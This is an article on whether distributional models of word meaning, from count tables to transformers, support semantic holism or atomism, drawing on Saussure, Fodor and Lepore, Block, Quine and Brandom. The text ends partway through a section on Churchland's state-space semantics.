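# Can relations between words fix meaning? Distributional models, holism and atomism

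## What a distributional model is, and what "fixing a meaning" could mean

Distributional semantics is the branch of computational linguistics that represents a word's meaning by the other words that occur around it in a large body of text, or corpus. It rests on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the more similar two words are in meaning, the more similar the contexts in which they occur. A distributional model gives each word a vector, a list of numbers computed from the word's contexts. Words with similar vectors count as similar in meaning. The large language models behind today's chatbots grew out of this approach.

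A distributional model is built only from text, so whatever its numbers capture about "dog" comes from the relations between "dog" and other words. Some philosophers and linguists have long thought that a word means what it does because of its place among other words. Others, above all Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, deny that meaning could work this way. A working model built only from such relations seems to support the first view, but whether it does depends on how the models work and on what the relations would have to fix.

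### Saussure, Harris and Firth

In *Course in General Linguistics*, published posthumously in 1916, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished a word's signification, the concept it expresses, from its value, which comes from its contrasts with other words of the same language. He compared words to coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one must know what it buys, such as bread, and how it compares with a one-franc piece. English "sheep" and French *mouton* can express the same concept but differ in value, because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both. French *louer* means both paying rent for a house and receiving it, for which German has separate verbs, *mieten* and *vermieten*. Saussure argued that if words stood for concepts that existed beforehand, each word would have an exact equivalent in every other language.

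It is hard to dispute that languages divide up the same things differently. But these examples are not enough to support Saussure's further conclusion that concepts are nothing but their differences from one another, since one can explain the contrast between "sheep" and "mutton" by pointing first at the animal and then at its meat.

The American linguist Zellig Harris turned contrast into a procedure for comparing meanings. In his 1954 example, quoted by Lenci and Sahlgren in *Distributional Semantics*, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are synonyms because they have almost identical surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. For Harris, the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their surroundings. He knew that this correspondence was imperfect. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, cite his remark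 that "bumped into a pole" can be said after a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

The widely quoted slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. His example was "ass", as in "You silly ass!", and he noted that "cows" occurs with "milk" but "tigresses" does not. But Firth thought the words that habitually occur with a word supply only part of its meaning. A full account also had to include the people present, the objects around them and non-verbal events. He is therefore a poor authority for the idea that relations between words are enough to fix meaning. Brunila and LaViolette find that Harris and Firth held distinct theories that diverged in many ways, and that the builders of the vector models of the 1990s mostly cited neither man, so the models' descent from them is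 partly a later attribution.

### Counting words

In the simplest kind of distributional model, a count model, the vector for a word records how often it occurs near each other word. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give a toy table with invented counts:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
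| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |

Each column is a dimension, one axis of a space, and each row places a word at a point in that space. The usual way to compare two words is cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly their vectors point the same way. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

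cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For "dog" and "cat", the numerator is 50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 2,714. The length of the "dog" vector is the square root of 50² + 77² + 3², about 91.9, and the length of the "cat" vector is about 48.2. The product of the lengths is about 4,428, so the cosine is 2,714 / 4,428, or 0.61. The same calculation gives 911 / 4,414 = 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 134 / 2,316 = 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". "Dog" and "cat" come out as similar because both often occur with "paws", though "bark" lowers their similarity because it occurs much more often with "dog". Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of overall frequency, so a corpus twice as long with the same patterns of word use would double every count but leave every cosine unchanged.

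A real model has a column for each of many thousands of words. Its builder must decide how many words on either side count as "near", whether to count very common words such as "the", and whether the table should hold raw counts or a score for how much more often two words meet than chance would predict. These choices affect what sort of similarity the model measures. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, built two models from the same ten million words of school-level English. In one, words were close if they occurred in the same passages of about 150 words, and the words closest to "knife" included "cut", "blade", and Noni and Nimuk, the names of a boy and his dog in a story where a knife matters. In the other, words were close if the same words appeared within two places of them on either side, and "knife" was close to "hammer", "shovel" and "spoon".

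The second kind of model groups words that could replace one another in a sentence, which is a broad notion of similarity. "Good" and "bad" both fit before "news", so such a model tends to place them close together even though they are opposites.

### Fewer dimensions

Tables with thousands of columns are unwieldy and mostly zeros, so model builders compress them. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds new axes, each a weighted sum of the old columns. It ranks these axes by how much of the table each accounts for, and the builder keeps the first few and discards the rest.

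For the toy table, the method gives a first axis of roughly 0.65 × "paws" + 0.76 × "bark" + 0.09 × "wing", and a second of roughly −0.28 × "paws" + 0.12 × "bark" + 0.95 × "wing". On these two axes, "dog" is at about (91, −2), "cat" at (34, −11) and "bird" at (12, 46). The axes preserve about 90% of the table's sum of squared counts. They lose mostly the contrast between "paws" and "bark", so the cosine of "dog" and "cat" rises from 0.61 to 0.96.

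Before the compression, the 77 in the row for "dog" meant that "dog" occurred near "bark" 77 times. The 91 summarizes a pattern across all three columns, so it doesn't correspond to any single word in the corpus. With three columns, someone might still label the first axis "four-legged". Labelling gets much harder when a few hundred axes each blend tens of thousands of columns, and whether such dimensions have meanings of their own is disputed. Boleda (2020), in *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, describes them as lacking intrinsic meaning and emphasizes the geometry, meaning which words lie near which.

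### From counting to prediction

Since 2013 most builders have trained neural networks instead of counting. The change came with word2vec, a program by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, explains how one version of it works. Every word starts with a random vector. The program takes a stretch of text with one word missing, averages the vectors of the remaining words, and guesses the word whose vector is closest to that average. The guess is usually wrong at first, so the program adjusts the vectors slightly to bring the right word closer to the average, then moves on to the next stretch. After many rounds, words that fill the same gaps have similar vectors. In the example that Grindrod and colleagues use, a vocabulary of 10,000 words passes through a middle layer of 300 units, so each word ends up with 300 numbers,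 and nobody decides beforehand what any of them should record.

The results can be fine-grained. "Man", "lad", "chap" and "guy" all refer roughly to adult male humans. But in one model that Boleda describes, the nearest neighbour of "lad" is "boy", with "lass" and "youngster" also close, while "chap" and "guy" are neighbours of each other.

Word2vec gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. That is awkward for "bark", which can mean the sound a dog makes or the covering of a tree. In a real corpus, "bird" would surely sometimes appear near "bark" in the tree sense. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, deal with this by recomputing each word's vector in context. A mechanism called self-attention replaces the vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the words in the passage, where the weights are positive, add up to 1, and depend on comparisons between the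 words. Each layer of the network runs many of these mechanisms in parallel, so "bark" near "oak" ends up with a different vector from "bark" near "puppy". Grindrod and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the distributional approach, since it still starts from a vector that captures a word's distribution. They make an exception for the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which often uses people's judgements of the model's answers.

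### Holism, molecularism, atomism

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. Grindrod and colleagues use a slightly looser formulation from the philosopher Eli Dresner, on which relations among all or many of a language's expressions are part of what makes those expressions mean what they do. This formulation does not specify the kind of relation. Many holists in philosophy have had inference in mind. A word's inferential role is the set of inferences it takes part in, such as the one from "is a squirrel" to "is an animal". In a distributional model, words are related by their occurrence in text. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the theories behind such models lean strongly towards holism but do not strictly require it. The best-known objection to holism is the instability objection,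 that a change in one word's use would change the meaning of every word.

Molecularism is the view that a word's meaning depends on a small set of other words, not on all of them. "Bachelor" might depend on "unmarried" and "man" but not on "wing". A molecularist needs a way to pick out that set, and the traditional tool is the analytic/synthetic distinction, the disputed line between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) gives "Bachelors are unmarried" as an example of an analytic sentence and "Aldo's uncle is a bachelor" as an example of a synthetic one.

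Atomism is the view that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. On this view, "dog" could mean exactly what it does in a language with no words for cats, paws or animals. Its meaning must come from outside the rest of the vocabulary, most naturally from some connection between the word and dogs. An atomist can still agree that all bachelors are necessarily unmarried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor took supposed links of meaning like this one to be necessary connections between the things the words apply to.

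### Two readings of the hypothesis

An atomist can also accept everything in the worked example above. Suppose that "dog" means what it does because of a connection with dogs. Dogs have paws and bark, and people write about what dogs have and do, so "dog" will still turn up near "paws" and "bark", and the vectors will be the same. This is the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis, on which distribution reflects a meaning that something else has fixed. On the strong reading, distribution itself fixes the meaning.

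The terms come from Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, though his strong version is narrower. It is the causal claim that repeated encounters with a word in context shape a speaker's mental representation of it. That could be true even if the strong reading defined here is false. For example, someone might learn the word "manatee" entirely from books, and the word might still mean what it does because of its connection with a certain sea mammal. Arseniev-Koehler gives a reading closer to the one that matters for the dispute with the atomists, on which a word's meaning is its pattern of use.

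Arseniev-Koehler reports that cosines from well-trained models agree closely with people's ratings of how similar words are. Both readings predict this agreement, so it doesn't favour the strong one over the weak one. Boleda describes models as reverse-engineering meaning from use, which fits the weak reading very well. Defenders of the strong reading therefore need a further argument, and some have offered one. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) defends a strong view of what an expression means in general, as distinct from what a speaker means by it on an occasion. Sahlgren holds that distributional models give a full account of meaning if one accepts the structuralist picture that goes back to Saussure, in which relations between words are the only meanings there are. Meanings are then "in the text" rather than in people's heads or in the world. This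 reply to the critics depends on a definition of meaning that they reject.

### Which word, which role, which thing

"Fixing a meaning" can stand for at least three different achievements, and relations between words might manage one without another.

Matching is finding which item in one system of words or concepts corresponds to which item in another. Suppose we have a second table of cosines, from French text, with the words hidden. Items X and Y have a cosine of 0.60, X and Z 0.20, and Y and Z 0.05. In the English table, "bird" is the word least similar to the other two, so Z is *oiseau*. "Dog" is closer to "bird" than "cat" is, so X is *chien* and Y is *chat*. The cosines alone are enough to match these words. If the two lower cosines were equal in both languages, we could not tell *chien* from *chat*. A perfect match may also not exist, as *louer* and its two German counterparts show.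 Someone who knew neither English nor French could do this matching without learning that any of the words had to do with animals.

A word's role is its place in its own system: which words it occurs with, which it can replace, and which inferences it takes part in. Relations between words fix the first two more or less by definition, but how much of the third they also fix is an open question. "The news is good" rules out "The news is bad", yet "good" and "bad" occur in much the same places, and a high cosine between them does not show that they conflict. So a model might get the distributional part of a word's role right and still leave out part of the role that philosophers have cared about.

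Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing it stands for. The philosopher Diego Marconi, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes two abilities involved in knowing a word. Inferential competence is knowing how the word connects with other words, and referential competence is being able to apply it, for instance to call a horse "horse". A zoologist who has only read about manatees may have much inferential competence with the word "manatee" but little referential competence, while someone who grew up among manatees may have the reverse. Some patients with brain damage have lost one ability and kept the other. The linguist Barbara Partee argued in 1981 that rules linking words to words, such as the rule that no bachelor is married, exclude some interpretations of a language but never leave only the intended one. She held that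 this requires grounding, a connection between language and something other than language. Referential grounding, which connects a word to what it stands for, is easily confused with sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to perception and action.

Two words can have the same reference without having the same role, and the reverse is also possible. *Mouton* and "sheep" have different roles, but on Sahlgren's reading they may well refer to the same animals. (Saussure himself used "signification" to mean a concept in the mind, not an animal.) For the reverse case, philosophers use Hilary Putnam's story of a distant planet whose rivers contain something that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, the word "water" would have had the same role there as on Earth, but on Putnam's view it would have referred to something else. Some philosophers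 respond with a two-factor theory, in which meaning has an inner part, the word's role, and an outer part, its reference, and neither determines the other.

So an argument about one of the three need not settle the others. If Partee is right, no quantity of text will by itself pick out the animals that "dog" stands for. But the French table would be just as easy to decode, and "dog" would still have its role among "paws" and "bark". Similarly, a program that matched every French word with its English counterpart would not affect Partee's argument, unless one language already had its reference from some other source and the match could pass it on to the other.

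## Philosophical argument: the cases for holism and for atomism

Philosophers who favour holism have mostly started from inference. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet a person can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without self-contradiction, so the two expressions seem to differ in meaning. One explanation is that they have different roles in the language. Anyone who knows English can infer "this rises in the morning" from "this is the Morning Star", but inferring it from "this is the Evening Star" requires some knowledge of astronomy. Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, trace this explanation to the logician Gottlob Frege.

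Holists add that once inferences matter to meaning at all, there is no good place to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the argument in roughly this form:

1. Some of the inferences a word takes part in belong to its meaning.
2. If some of them belong to its meaning, all of them do.
3. So all the inferences a word takes part in belong to its meaning.

Since inferences run from word to word, the conclusion links the meanings of all the words in a vocabulary. "Squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". One can even infer "is not a building" directly from "is a squirrel".

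Atomists deny the opening premise. They hold that people can infer "animal" from "dog" simply because they know about dogs. Molecularists hold that some but not all inferences belong to a word's meaning. They might count the inference from "kill" to "cause to die" as part of the meaning of "kill", but not the inference from "kill" to "risk prison".

Molecularists have traditionally used the analytic/synthetic distinction to choose which inferences make up a word's meaning. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the distinction, arguing that nobody had explained what it is for a sentence to be true by meaning alone. The usual explanations appeal to synonymy or definition, which are no clearer than analyticity itself. Quine also held that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can keep or give up almost any sentence if we adjust enough others. For example, people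 once inferred "is a fish" from "is a whale" and later stopped. The word "whale" may have changed its meaning, or people may have learned something about whales. If Quine is right, no fact determines which of these happened. And if nothing separates the inferences that make up a word's meaning from those that reflect beliefs about the world, a theorist who counts some inferences as part of the meaning has no grounds for excluding the rest.

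Fodor and Lepore object that this is a slippery-slope argument. They compare it to arguing that every hill is a mountain because there is no principled line between the two. The comparison is a little unfair to Quine, who doubted that any sentence is true by meaning alone and was not just pointing to borderline cases. But the argument works only if the analytic/synthetic distinction fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have grown more hopeful about reviving that distinction.

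Reviving the analytic–synthetic distinction might still not give the molecularist enough to tell the meanings of different words apart. In *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, Ned Block (1993) points out that the traditional analytic truths about cats have exact counterparts for dogs. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. Without the words "cat" and "kitten", the truths about cats would fit dogs equally well.

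The case for holism has another gap. Every use of every word might help to determine what "dog" means without each new use changing that meaning. Similarly, a student's final grade may depend on every mark in every exam, yet one extra mark usually leaves the grade unchanged. Full holism also requires that any change in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. Refuting atomism and molecularism doesn't establish this further claim, which needs a positive theory of what meaning is. Identifying a word's meaning with its row in a table of counts would be such a theory, since one more "dog" near "paws" turns the 50 in the earlier toy table into 51. Even then, the rows for "cat" and "bird" stay the same until someone compresses the table, which shifts the axes for every word.

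### What instability would cost

Suppose Ann believes that dogs make good pets, then changes her mind after one bites her. If all her inferences with "dog" and "pet" are part of what those words mean, both words now mean something different when she uses them. The sentence she now rejects doesn't mean what it meant when she accepted it, so there is no single claim that she first accepted and then rejected.

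The same problem arises for disagreement. If Ben still thinks that dogs make good pets, he and Ann mean different things by the sentence, so they don't contradict each other when he affirms it and she denies it. Communication becomes either impossible or pointless, because Ben understands Ann perfectly only if he already shares all her beliefs. Psychology also loses its laws. It seems safe to say that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually drink it, but this generalization covers many people only if they can share that belief. Ordinary reasoning is also undermined, because drawing a new conclusion changes what the words in the premises meant.

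Fodor and Lepore grant that a determined holist could accept all this, but few do. Many holists answer that Ann and Ben mean nearly the same thing. Others adopt a two-factor theory, like the one Block (1986) outlined in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, which lets Ann's and Ben's words share a reference while differing in role. The remaining replies change whose inferences count towards meaning, or when they count.

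Contextualists such as the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami say that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation affect what words mean in it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone offers sugar with coffee. Two people may have very different beliefs about sugar, but only its sweetness, look and texture are relevant to the offer, and they probably agree about those. This reply works less well for disagreements, where the disputed belief is relevant but not shared. Bilgrami stipulates that the meaning in a context covers only what both parties accept. This preserves shared meaning but makes it less useful for explaining behaviour, because people in an argument act on the beliefs they are arguing about.

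Transformers are an example of meaning that shifts with context. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes that these models do interpret sentences and asks what theory of meaning their design amounts to. A transformer stores one standing vector for each word, and self-attention then alters it in every passage. In BERT, which Google released in 2018, the nearest neighbours of the standing vector for "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". Those of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", because one vector covers both the geological and the musical sense.

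Grindrod places this design between two positions in the philosophy of language. Semantic minimalists hold that each sentence has a literal content that stays the same across contexts. Radical contextualists hold that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. The standing vectors have the same format as the contextual ones and carry much information about meaning, which favours the minimalists. But self-attention almost always changes them, which is closer to what the contextualists expect.

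Herman Cappelen and Lepore argued in 2005 that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. As Grindrod notes, a system that handled language well while the meanings of all its words shifted with context would begin to count against their argument, although a transformer is not a pure example because it has standing vectors. Transformers give less support to the reply to the instability objection. Bilgrami needs context to remove differences between speakers, whereas self-attention adds further differences. For example, the words of "Birds fly" get different vectors when the sentence follows the unrelated sentence "London is the capital of England".

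Another reply is that meaning depends on shared social use. For Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, a word's meaning depends on the inferences that a community endorses, so Ann and Ben can mean the same by "dog" even though they reason differently about dogs. A distributional model resembles this kind of holism more than the kind that bases meaning on each speaker's own inferences, since its corpus pools the writing of many people. But a defender of this view has to say whether the majority or the experts decide which inferences the community endorses. Expert opinion about something also changes every day, and on a holist view each change alters the meanings of words throughout the vocabulary. Ann and Ben could then understand each other, but strictly speaking they could not understand last year's newspaper, because its words had different meanings when it was written.

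Brandom also appeals to the inferences people should draw, which vary less than the ones they do draw. The correct inference about gold's atomic number stays the same even if people's beliefs about it differ. This reply helps less with prices. If gold becomes more expensive than platinum, people should stop inferring "is worth less than platinum" from "is gold", yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the word "gold" has surely not changed its meaning. Holists like Block, who want meanings to explain what goes on in a person's head, can't use either of Brandom's replies.

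### "Pet fish"

Fodor and Lepore's other main objection concerns phrases. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its words and the way grammar combines them. Fodor and Lepore call compositionality non-negotiable. It would explain how people understand an unlimited number of new sentences, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

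In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can usually infer from "Kim has a pet fish" that Kim's pet weighs less than three ounces. "Pet fish" inherits some inferences from its words, such as "has gills" from "fish". But the inference about weight doesn't follow from "pet", since Great Danes are pets, or from "fish", since tuna are fish, or from combining the two words' inferences. It comes from knowing what sort of fish people keep at home. So the phrase's inferential role contains something that the roles of its words seem not to supply. If meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, meanings can't be inferential roles.

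Lists of weighted features, which are closely related to vectors, have the same problem. In *Compositionality*'s version, the list for "pet" gives most weight to four legs, fur and playfulness, while the list for "fish" describes something between a trout and a salmon. It is hard to find an operation on those two lists that produces a description of a goldfish.

One way out is to identify a word's meaning with its role in analytic inferences only. These roles do compose, but the proposal relies on the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore argue that this creates a dilemma for holists. If the distinction is sound, there is a principled way to count some inferences as part of meaning without counting them all. If it isn't, compositionality excludes all inferences from meaning, so the argument for holism can't start from the premise that some belong to it.

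The philosopher Hartry Field had suggested treating inferential roles as probabilities, namely how likely a speaker takes a sentence to be given each other sentence. Fodor and Lepore object that probabilities don't compose either. Two invented towns show the difficulty:

| Weighing under three ounces | Pets | Fish | Pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 45 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 45 of 50 |
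| Weston | 45 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 5 of 50 |

In Easton all the light pets are fish, while in Weston most are hamsters. The figures for pets and for fish are the same in both towns, so no rule could give the last column from the other two.

Block replies that such figures leave out most of a word's role. The role of "snake" includes the inference to "dangerous if rattling", and the role of "pet" would also include the inference to "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". "Pet" then has different roles in Easton and Weston, and the role of "pet fish" does follow from the roles of its words. Fodor and Lepore had objected that counting such inferences as part of a word's role would make "rattling snakes are dangerous" true by meaning, which they found preposterous. Block answers that they can't just assert that "dangerous if rattling" is not part of what "snake" means, since holists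 and their critics disagree about exactly that. And if their worry is that people with different beliefs about snakes would mean different things, they are repeating the instability objection.

Block seems right that compositionality gives no separate refutation of holism. Block suggests taking a word's role to be the set of roles of all the sentences that contain it, so that one could find the role of "Water floats ships" by looking it up in the role of "water". This makes roles compositional, but it doesn't explain how people understand sentences they have never met, which is one of the main things compositionality was supposed to explain. Block accepts that explaining this takes a further, psychological theory.

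Brandom gives up strict compositionality but keeps recursion. On this view, the meanings of expressions at one level of complexity depend on the meanings of those at the level below, even if the words in a phrase do not fully determine its meaning. Brandom thinks this is enough to explain how people learn a language and why its sentences form systematic patterns. The philosopher McCullagh adds that the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous", Fodor and Lepore's example, would be harmless if it could belong to the stock of meanings from which speakers build the rest. Only strict, word-by-word compositionality rules this out; requiring the stock to be finite does not. Fodor and Lepore would insist on the strict form, because they hold that the content of words comes before the content of sentences.

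Paul Horwich, in *A fresh look at compositionality*, argues that the principle of compositionality can't decide between holism and atomism. Whatever properties give "Mars" and "rotates" their meanings, "Mars rotates" can get its meaning from the application of a predicate with one property to a name with the other. Transformers illustrate how little the principle requires. Adding up word vectors isn't enough, because it ignores word order and gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same sum. A transformer takes account of order and computes new vectors for the words in "pet fish" from their old ones. While its weights stay fixed, the result depends only on the words and their arrangement, so it is compositional in the formal sense. But the weights come from training on text that includes passages about goldfish, and the result can reflect knowledge of them.

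### Can atomism do better?

An atomist has to explain what connects a word to the world independently of other words. *Reference and Naturalism* (Bilgrami 1998) summarizes Fodor's theory, on which a mental symbol means horse because horses cause it to occur. The connection must be law-like, so that it would also hold for horses nobody has met. This connection can be described without mentioning any other symbol, so a creature could in principle have the concept of a horse and no other concepts.

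Causal theories of meaning have trouble explaining mistakes. On a dark night, a cow may cause someone to think "horse". If a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, this one means horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night, and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor's answer, asymmetric dependence, is that a symbol gets its meaning from the causal link on which its other links depend. Cows cause "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped causing "horse", cows that look like horses would stop too, but horses would still cause it if people stopped mistaking cows for them.

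It's hard to show that the dependence this theory requires runs in the right direction. Horses cause "horse" only through how they look, sound or smell. If those appearances stopped causing "horse", horses would stop causing it too, so the theory may imply that the symbol means a certain appearance. An atomist can reply that no single appearance is essential. Another problem is that whether a horse-shaped figure makes someone think "horse" depends on their background beliefs, such as whether they believe they are in a waxworks. A theory that includes such beliefs among its conditions makes meaning depend on other concepts again. Rival theories appeal to ideal conditions, or to the period in which the person learned the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no version convincingly excludes apparent errors from a word's meaning.

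In other causal theories, a word's meaning depends on the occasion when the word was first given that meaning. But whoever first pointed at a cat and said "cat" was also pointing at a mammal and an animal. Some belief about the relevant sort of thing has to determine which of these the word means, so the theory begins to look molecularist.

Atomists also need to explain how someone can have two names for one thing without realizing it, as with the Morning Star and the Evening Star. Bilgrami uses Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who learns in Paris to say "Londres est jolie", later moves to an ugly part of London, and concludes that London is not pretty, without realizing that London and "Londres" are the same city. If meaning is only reference, Pierre believes a contradiction, although he reasons well. Fodor's solution is that Pierre has two mental symbols for London, which differ in form but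 not in meaning.

Bilgrami objects that the puzzle can arise with a single name. In another of Kripke's cases, someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and takes them for two men. Fodor can suppose that this person has two hidden symbols, "Paderewski-1" and "Paderewski-2". But the only reason to suppose so is that the person fails to draw inferences from one to the other, which means we are counting symbols by their inferential role. An atomist might accept that how people reason is evidence of which symbols they have, and still deny that reasoning gives the symbols their meanings.

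A causal theory suits words like "cat" and "red", but words like "unless" and "of" don't seem to stand for anything that could cause their use. "Big" and "quickly" are difficult too. Holists can explain every word in the same way, while atomists seem to need a separate theory for these. They could limit the causal theory to words like "cat" and explain "unless" by the inferences it supports, such as the step from "We'll go unless it rains" and "It won't rain" to "We'll go". That is sensible, but it accepts the holist's opening premise for part of the vocabulary.

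Atomism has a better record in formal semantics, as the philosopher Jason Stanley has stressed. Theories that pair "dog" with the set of dogs, and use such pairings to specify when sentences are true, have achieved more than theories that pair it with a set of inferences. But theories of the first kind don't explain what connects the word with dogs. Fodor and Lepore themselves admit that atomism is austere. If words have meaning relations only with the world, there are no meaning relations between words for linguists to study.

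### From company to consequence

The arguments for holism discussed so far don't involve word counts. Fodor and Lepore provisionally let "infer" cover even mere associations, and on that reading co-occurrence might count as inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its October 2026 revision, includes distributional theories among those that lead to holism. But unlike co-occurrence, an inference in the usual sense can be good or bad and can rule things out.

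Opposites such as "good" and "bad" or "hot" and "cold" have similar vectors, although each word excludes the other. In *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) compared opposites with pairs of words in three other relations. Opposites stood out because they co-occur strongly, close to each other and in a preferred order. So a model that records which words appear side by side can pick up something that similarity of contexts misses. These patterns still don't establish that one word excludes the other, since "salt" and "pepper" also occur close together and in a usual order but are not incompatible.

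Whole sentences may reveal more. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which would be a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which would be redundant. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation. If speakers always avoided redundancy, one could detect entailment from probabilities alone, as Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, explain. To test whether sentence *x* entails sentence *y*, compute

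score(*x*, *y*) = log p(*x y*) − log p(*x* end) − log p(*y y*) + log p(*y* end)

where p(*x y*) is the probability of *x* followed by *y*, and "end" marks the end of a text. The first two terms measure how likely *y* is after *x*. The other two subtract how likely *y* is after itself, where it is as redundant as a sentence can be. A score near zero means that *y* is just as redundant after *x*, which suggests that *x* entails it.

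Merrill and colleagues ran the test on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, released between 2019 and 2023. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, though imperfectly, and models that predicted text better usually did better on the test. But entailed sentences tended to be more likely continuations, the reverse of the original prediction. That prediction held only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

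The reason seems to be that people repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. In samples of real text, about 0.24% of Wikipedia sentences and 1.9% of sentences in a news collection followed from the five sentences before them. The researchers roughly estimate that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000.

Text carries information about entailment, and a model can absorb some of it by learning to predict words. This gives some reason to hope that inferential roles can be recovered from distribution. But Merrill and colleagues learned which way to read the scores by comparing them with sentence pairs that people had already labelled. A defender of the strong reading, on which distribution itself fixes meaning, can say that some more complicated rule would find the entailments without labels. Until someone states such a rule,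 the results fit the weak reading equally well, on which people reason with meanings they already have and their writing reflects that reasoning.

### What people say and what they ought to say

If most writers in a corpus call whales fish, the counts for "whale" record this usage but not that it is wrong. In *Distribution is not enough*, Lücking, Cooper and colleagues (2019) follow the philosopher Colin McGinn in arguing that a theory of meaning has to separate correct from incorrect uses of a word, and that facts about how people use it are not enough to do so. The builder of a distributional model could label the correct uses in advance, but then the knowledge of meaning would come from the labels, not the distribution.

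Text contains corrections, such as "a whale is not a fish", but these are also uses of words and can also be wrong. Going by the majority of uses doesn't help when the majority is mistaken.

If this objection succeeds, it counts against the claim that distribution alone fixes meaning. It doesn't support atomism, which faces much the same difficulty in the disjunction problem. Fodor starts with facts about what causes a symbol to occur and needs a standard by which some of those occurrences are mistakes. The objection also doesn't refute every kind of holism. Brandom builds norms into inferential roles from the start, but distributional models can't do the same with counts of what people write, because those counts are not norms.

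Lücking and colleagues also discuss words whose use depends on the situation. "I" refers to the speaker and "you" to the person addressed, and the neighbouring words often don't show who they are. "John" names many different people. When someone says "I found an earring yesterday" and a friend asks "Where?", the question is about a place that nobody has mentioned. A transformer can handle such cases better than a model with one fixed vector per word, at least in a transcript that names the speakers, but it still connects "I" with a name in the text rather than with the person speaking.

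Lücking and colleagues propose a learning game instead. A mother, a father and a child take turns as speaker, listener and bystander, and the speaker says that one of them is dirty, using "I", "you" or "she". There are 18 possible situations, because the parts can be assigned in six ways and any of the three people might be dirty. The parents respond to the child's attempts with "right" or "wrong", and the child becomes more likely to reuse pronouns that have worked. Lücking and colleagues predict, without running a simulation, that the child will end up using the pronouns as the parents do. The parents' corrections give the child a standard of correct use, which word counts don't provide, but that standard is only the parents' own usage. If the parents had swapped "I" and "you", the child would learn the swapped meanings.

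## Philosophical argument: similarity of meaning and the choice of dimensions

Many holists answer the instability objection by saying that Ann and Ben still mean nearly the same thing by "dog", even though they have different beliefs about dogs. They hold that similar meanings are enough for the two to understand each other and to disagree.

This reply needs an account of what makes two meanings similar. The obvious account is that Ann and Ben mean similar things by "dog" because they share most of their beliefs about dogs, such as the belief that dogs are mammals. But they share that belief only if they mean the same thing by "mammal", and holism rules this out just as it does for "dog". Fodor made this charge of circularity in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the charge and adds that for some words, people's beliefs aren't similar even by a generous standard. Someone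 who grew up in Omaha and someone who has never been there may share very few beliefs about the city.

A two-factor theory can avoid the circle by counting Ann's belief and Ben's belief as the same if they are true in the same circumstances, which depends on what their words refer to. But then relations between words don't fix meaning on their own. A holist who wants to avoid reference needs a measure of similarity that doesn't start from shared beliefs, and the philosopher Paul Churchland thought geometry could provide one.

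### Churchland's state spaces

In Churchland's state-space semantics, concepts are points or regions in a space of possible brain activity, and concepts that lie close together have similar contents. In his example, a space for faces might have one dimension for the width of the nose, another for the distance between the eyes, and a third for the fullness of the mouth. Faces that look alike are near each other in this space. Churchland guessed that the space people actually use for faces has at least twenty dimensions.

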